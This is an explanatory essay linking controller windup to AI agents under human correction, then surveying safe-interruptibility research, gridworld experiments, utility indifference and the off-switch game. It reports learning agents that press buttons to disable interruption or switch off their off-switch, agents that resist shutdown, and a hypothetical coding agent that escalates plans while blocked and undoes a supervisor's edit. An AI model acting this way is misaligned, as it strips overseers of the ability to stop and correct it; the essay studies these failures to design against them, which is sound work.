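Some corrections begin as a temporary hold. Suppose the agent's target is a 100-line report, and the supervisor trims it to 80 lines by hand every morning for ten days. Each time, the agent finds 20 lines missing and adds half of that shortfall to its last request, so the request climbs by 10 lines a day, from 100 to 200. On the eleventh day, the supervisor stops trimming and leaves no standing rule. The report comes out at 200 lines, twice its target, and the next three are 150, 125 and 112.5 lines long.

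As with the rule that keeps only the first 80 lines, no request can reduce the error, so the overshoot grows with the length of the hold. Thirty days of trimming would lead to a report of 400 lines.

This problem appeared early in industrial control. In Control Global, Shinskey describes chemical reactors that operators filled with cold material while the temperature controller was running and a separate valve kept the steam shut off. By the time somebody opened that valve, the controller's stored total had reached its maximum, so the controller held its own steam valve wide open until the temperature passed its target. Shinskey warns that the overshoot is worse in a reaction that produces its own heat and could ruin the product.

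Engineers have several remedies, which we can adapt to the status report:

| Method | What the agent does during the hold | Request after ten days | Reports after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adds half the error every day | 200 | 200, 150, 125, then down to 100 |
| Conditional integration | Adds nothing while the supervisor is holding the length | 100 | 100 from the first day |
| Back-calculation | Subtracts the gap between its request and the published length, then adds half the error | 90 | 90, 95, 97.5, then up to 100 |
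| Tracking | Sets its request equal to the published length | 80 | 80, 90, 95, then up to 100 |

**Conditional integration** stops the accumulator from growing while some condition holds. *PID Control* notes that a controller can get stuck if it simply stops integrating whenever the error is large. Suppose the agent ignores errors above 15 lines, and the supervisor has raised her cut to 30 lines in three steps of 10. The agent has cancelled each step, so its request is now 130 lines. If she removes the whole cut at once, the report has 130 lines and stays at that length, because the error of 30 is too large for the agent to act on.

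A safer rule is to stop integrating only when the action is at its limit and the next update would push it further past it. For the report, this means the agent may lower its request during the hold but not raise it.

**Back-calculation** corrects the accumulator using the difference between the controller's request and what took effect. In the report, the request settles at 90 instead of 80 because the agent still adds half the error each day. Engineers usually spread the accumulator's correction over time. *PID Control* warns that, in controllers with derivative action, correcting too quickly lets a brief false reading reset the accumulator.

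**Tracking** makes the controller's output follow a supplied value, such as the length the supervisor chose. It prevents a jump when she ends the hold, because the next report has the same 80 lines as the last one she trimmed. But the target is still 100, so the agent starts adding lines again and her correction fades within a few days. If she wants the report to stay at 80 lines, she has to change the target to 80 before she ends the hold.

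Freezing the accumulator has another weakness, because conditions may change during the hold. Shinskey makes this point about controllers that share one valve, where only one controls it at a time. If the others merely stop integrating, their stored totals go out of date, so he recommends feeding the valve signal in use back to all of them. In the report example, suppose somebody upgrades the language model during the hold, and the new one writes 120 lines for every 100 requested. When the hold ends, the frozen request of 100 produces a report of 120 lines.

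All of these remedies require the agent to know that its action isn't taking effect. The harness can provide this information by recording the lengths of the draft and the published report. Comparing them shows that something shortened the draft, but not whether it was a person or a bug.

Shinskey also describes windup in *cascade control*, where one controller sets the target for another. If an operator switches the lower controller to manual, the upper one keeps raising or lowering a target that nothing is following. The same could happen if a supervising agent assigns the report to a writing agent and a person takes over the writing for a week. The supervising agent may keep sending longer requests, and the writing agent would receive them all when it restarts. Shinskey's remedy is to feed the lower loop's measured result back to the upper controller so that its accumulator stays up to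 date.

In a coding agent, windup may occur in the plan. If the harness rejects ten attempts to restore the retry limit, the agent may write more drastic steps in its notes each time, such as replacing the whole payment function. After the supervisor lifts the block, the agent may start with the most drastic step even though an ordinary edit would now work. To prevent this, the harness could mark those attempts as blocked by a person and clear the plans based on them when the block ends. This is an inference from windup in numerical controllers, not a reported result.

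### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

The effects of interruptions can also accumulate in training. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for working outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

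Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. Their definition has three parts: a function *I* that gives the probability that the agent should be interrupted in the current situation, the behaviour the interruption imposes, and a number *θ* that limits how often the agent complies. The agent follows the imposed behaviour with probability *θI* and otherwise follows its own policy.

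A learning method is *safely interruptible* if the limit *θ* can rise toward 1 while the agent's own policy still approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. This has to hold for any trigger and any imposed behaviour. *θ* has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it.

Whether a method qualifies depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward to an estimate of what comes next:

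- *Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action*
- *Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken*

Here *γ* is a discount on later rewards. If we ignore the discount and everything after the next action, the Q-learning value of going outside is 1, because carrying a box is the best action there. The Sarsa value is 0.5, because half the time the next action is the shutdown that a person imposed. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also prove that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one.

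The proofs guarantee the result only in the limit, and they assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. For an idealised agent that learns in a much wider range of environments, Orseau and Armstrong let *θ* rise as 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of steps. After a million steps, that agent would ignore an interruption about 7 percent of the time. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safe, and whether their approach suits interruptions that the agent knows about in advance.

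Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested two learning programs in a small simulated warehouse. The short route to the goal passed through a cell where the program had a 50 percent chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. A detour led to a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which learns from the behaviour it actually follows, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers made it learn from the action that was carried out instead of the one it had proposed, so even this method depends on an accurate record of which actions were carried out.

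Whether an agent is safe to interrupt depends on which quantity its learning method optimises, and whether that quantity includes the effect of other people's changes to the agent's actions. The difference between Q-learning and Sarsa had suggested that an agent is safe if it learns about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this isn't the deciding factor, by analysing a version of Sarsa that learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

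In one experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated each program's behaviour and, if the program exploited a flaw in the simulated task, stopped it from doing so in the real one. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulated task, where nobody would intervene. A method that searched directly for the highest total reward behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behaviour arguably preferable, even though it earned less reward, because it makes the fault in the reward obvious.

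They also found a drawback to ignoring interruptions. In another test, a program could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves would then be random. The programs that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch. Drinking and being interrupted both replaced the program's chosen actions with others, so a method that ignored one also ignored the other. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can avoid this by classifying the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the interruption as a change to the program's action. The designer has to supply that distinction because the program won't learn it.

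Safe interruptibility protects a person's ability to intervene, but it doesn't preserve the result of the intervention. Once the interruption ends, the agent returns to the policy it would have followed if it hadn't been interrupted. Tracking has the same limitation, as when the report grows back from 80 lines to 100. If the supervisor stops a safely interruptible coding agent and changes the retry limit, the agent shouldn't learn to avoid being stopped, but it may still restore five retries when it resumes.

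The guarantee also doesn't cover what a language-model agent writes in its notes. A harness could try to get a similar effect by leaving interrupted cycles out of the notes, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories from training is likely to introduce a bias. If the supervisor intervenes only on difficult payments, for example, notes without those cycles would make the job look easier than it is. It may be better to keep the cycles in the notes and label them as interrupted.

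### Utility indifference and the off-switch game

A related proposal, *utility indifference*, changes what the agent values instead of how it learns. As Orseau and Armstrong describe it, Armstrong proposed in 2015 to give an agent a "compensatory reward" for an interruption, and Soares and co-authors used the idea that year in their paper *Corrigibility* to make agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. If the warehouse robot expects a reward of 1 for carrying a box and 0 if somebody stops it, a compensatory reward of 1 removes its reason to avoid being stopped. This is for agents that plan ahead, whereas safe interruptibility addresses agents that learn from past interruptions. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the off switch working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists a tendency to repair such safety measures among the conditions that Soares and co-authors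 set. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits their paper with showing how hard it is to define a goal that meets all these conditions.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to think that the correction was right. The *off-switch game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) provides one by making the agent uncertain about what the person wants. The agent treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence about its goal, so the correction acts on the target as well as the plant. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent has an incentive to prevent overrides if it regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, because any chance of an override then makes success less likely.

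Uncertainty isn't always enough to make an agent accept a correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work by Garber and co-authors, in which even an agent that shares the person's goals may resist being switched off if it has information she lacks. A coding agent might restore five retries because it knows the bank already blocks repeat charges, although the supervisor may have had other reasons for her edit. The agent also has to know that she made the edit to learn anything from it. If a faulty script sets the limit to one and the agent mistakes the change for hers, it will keep the wrong limit.
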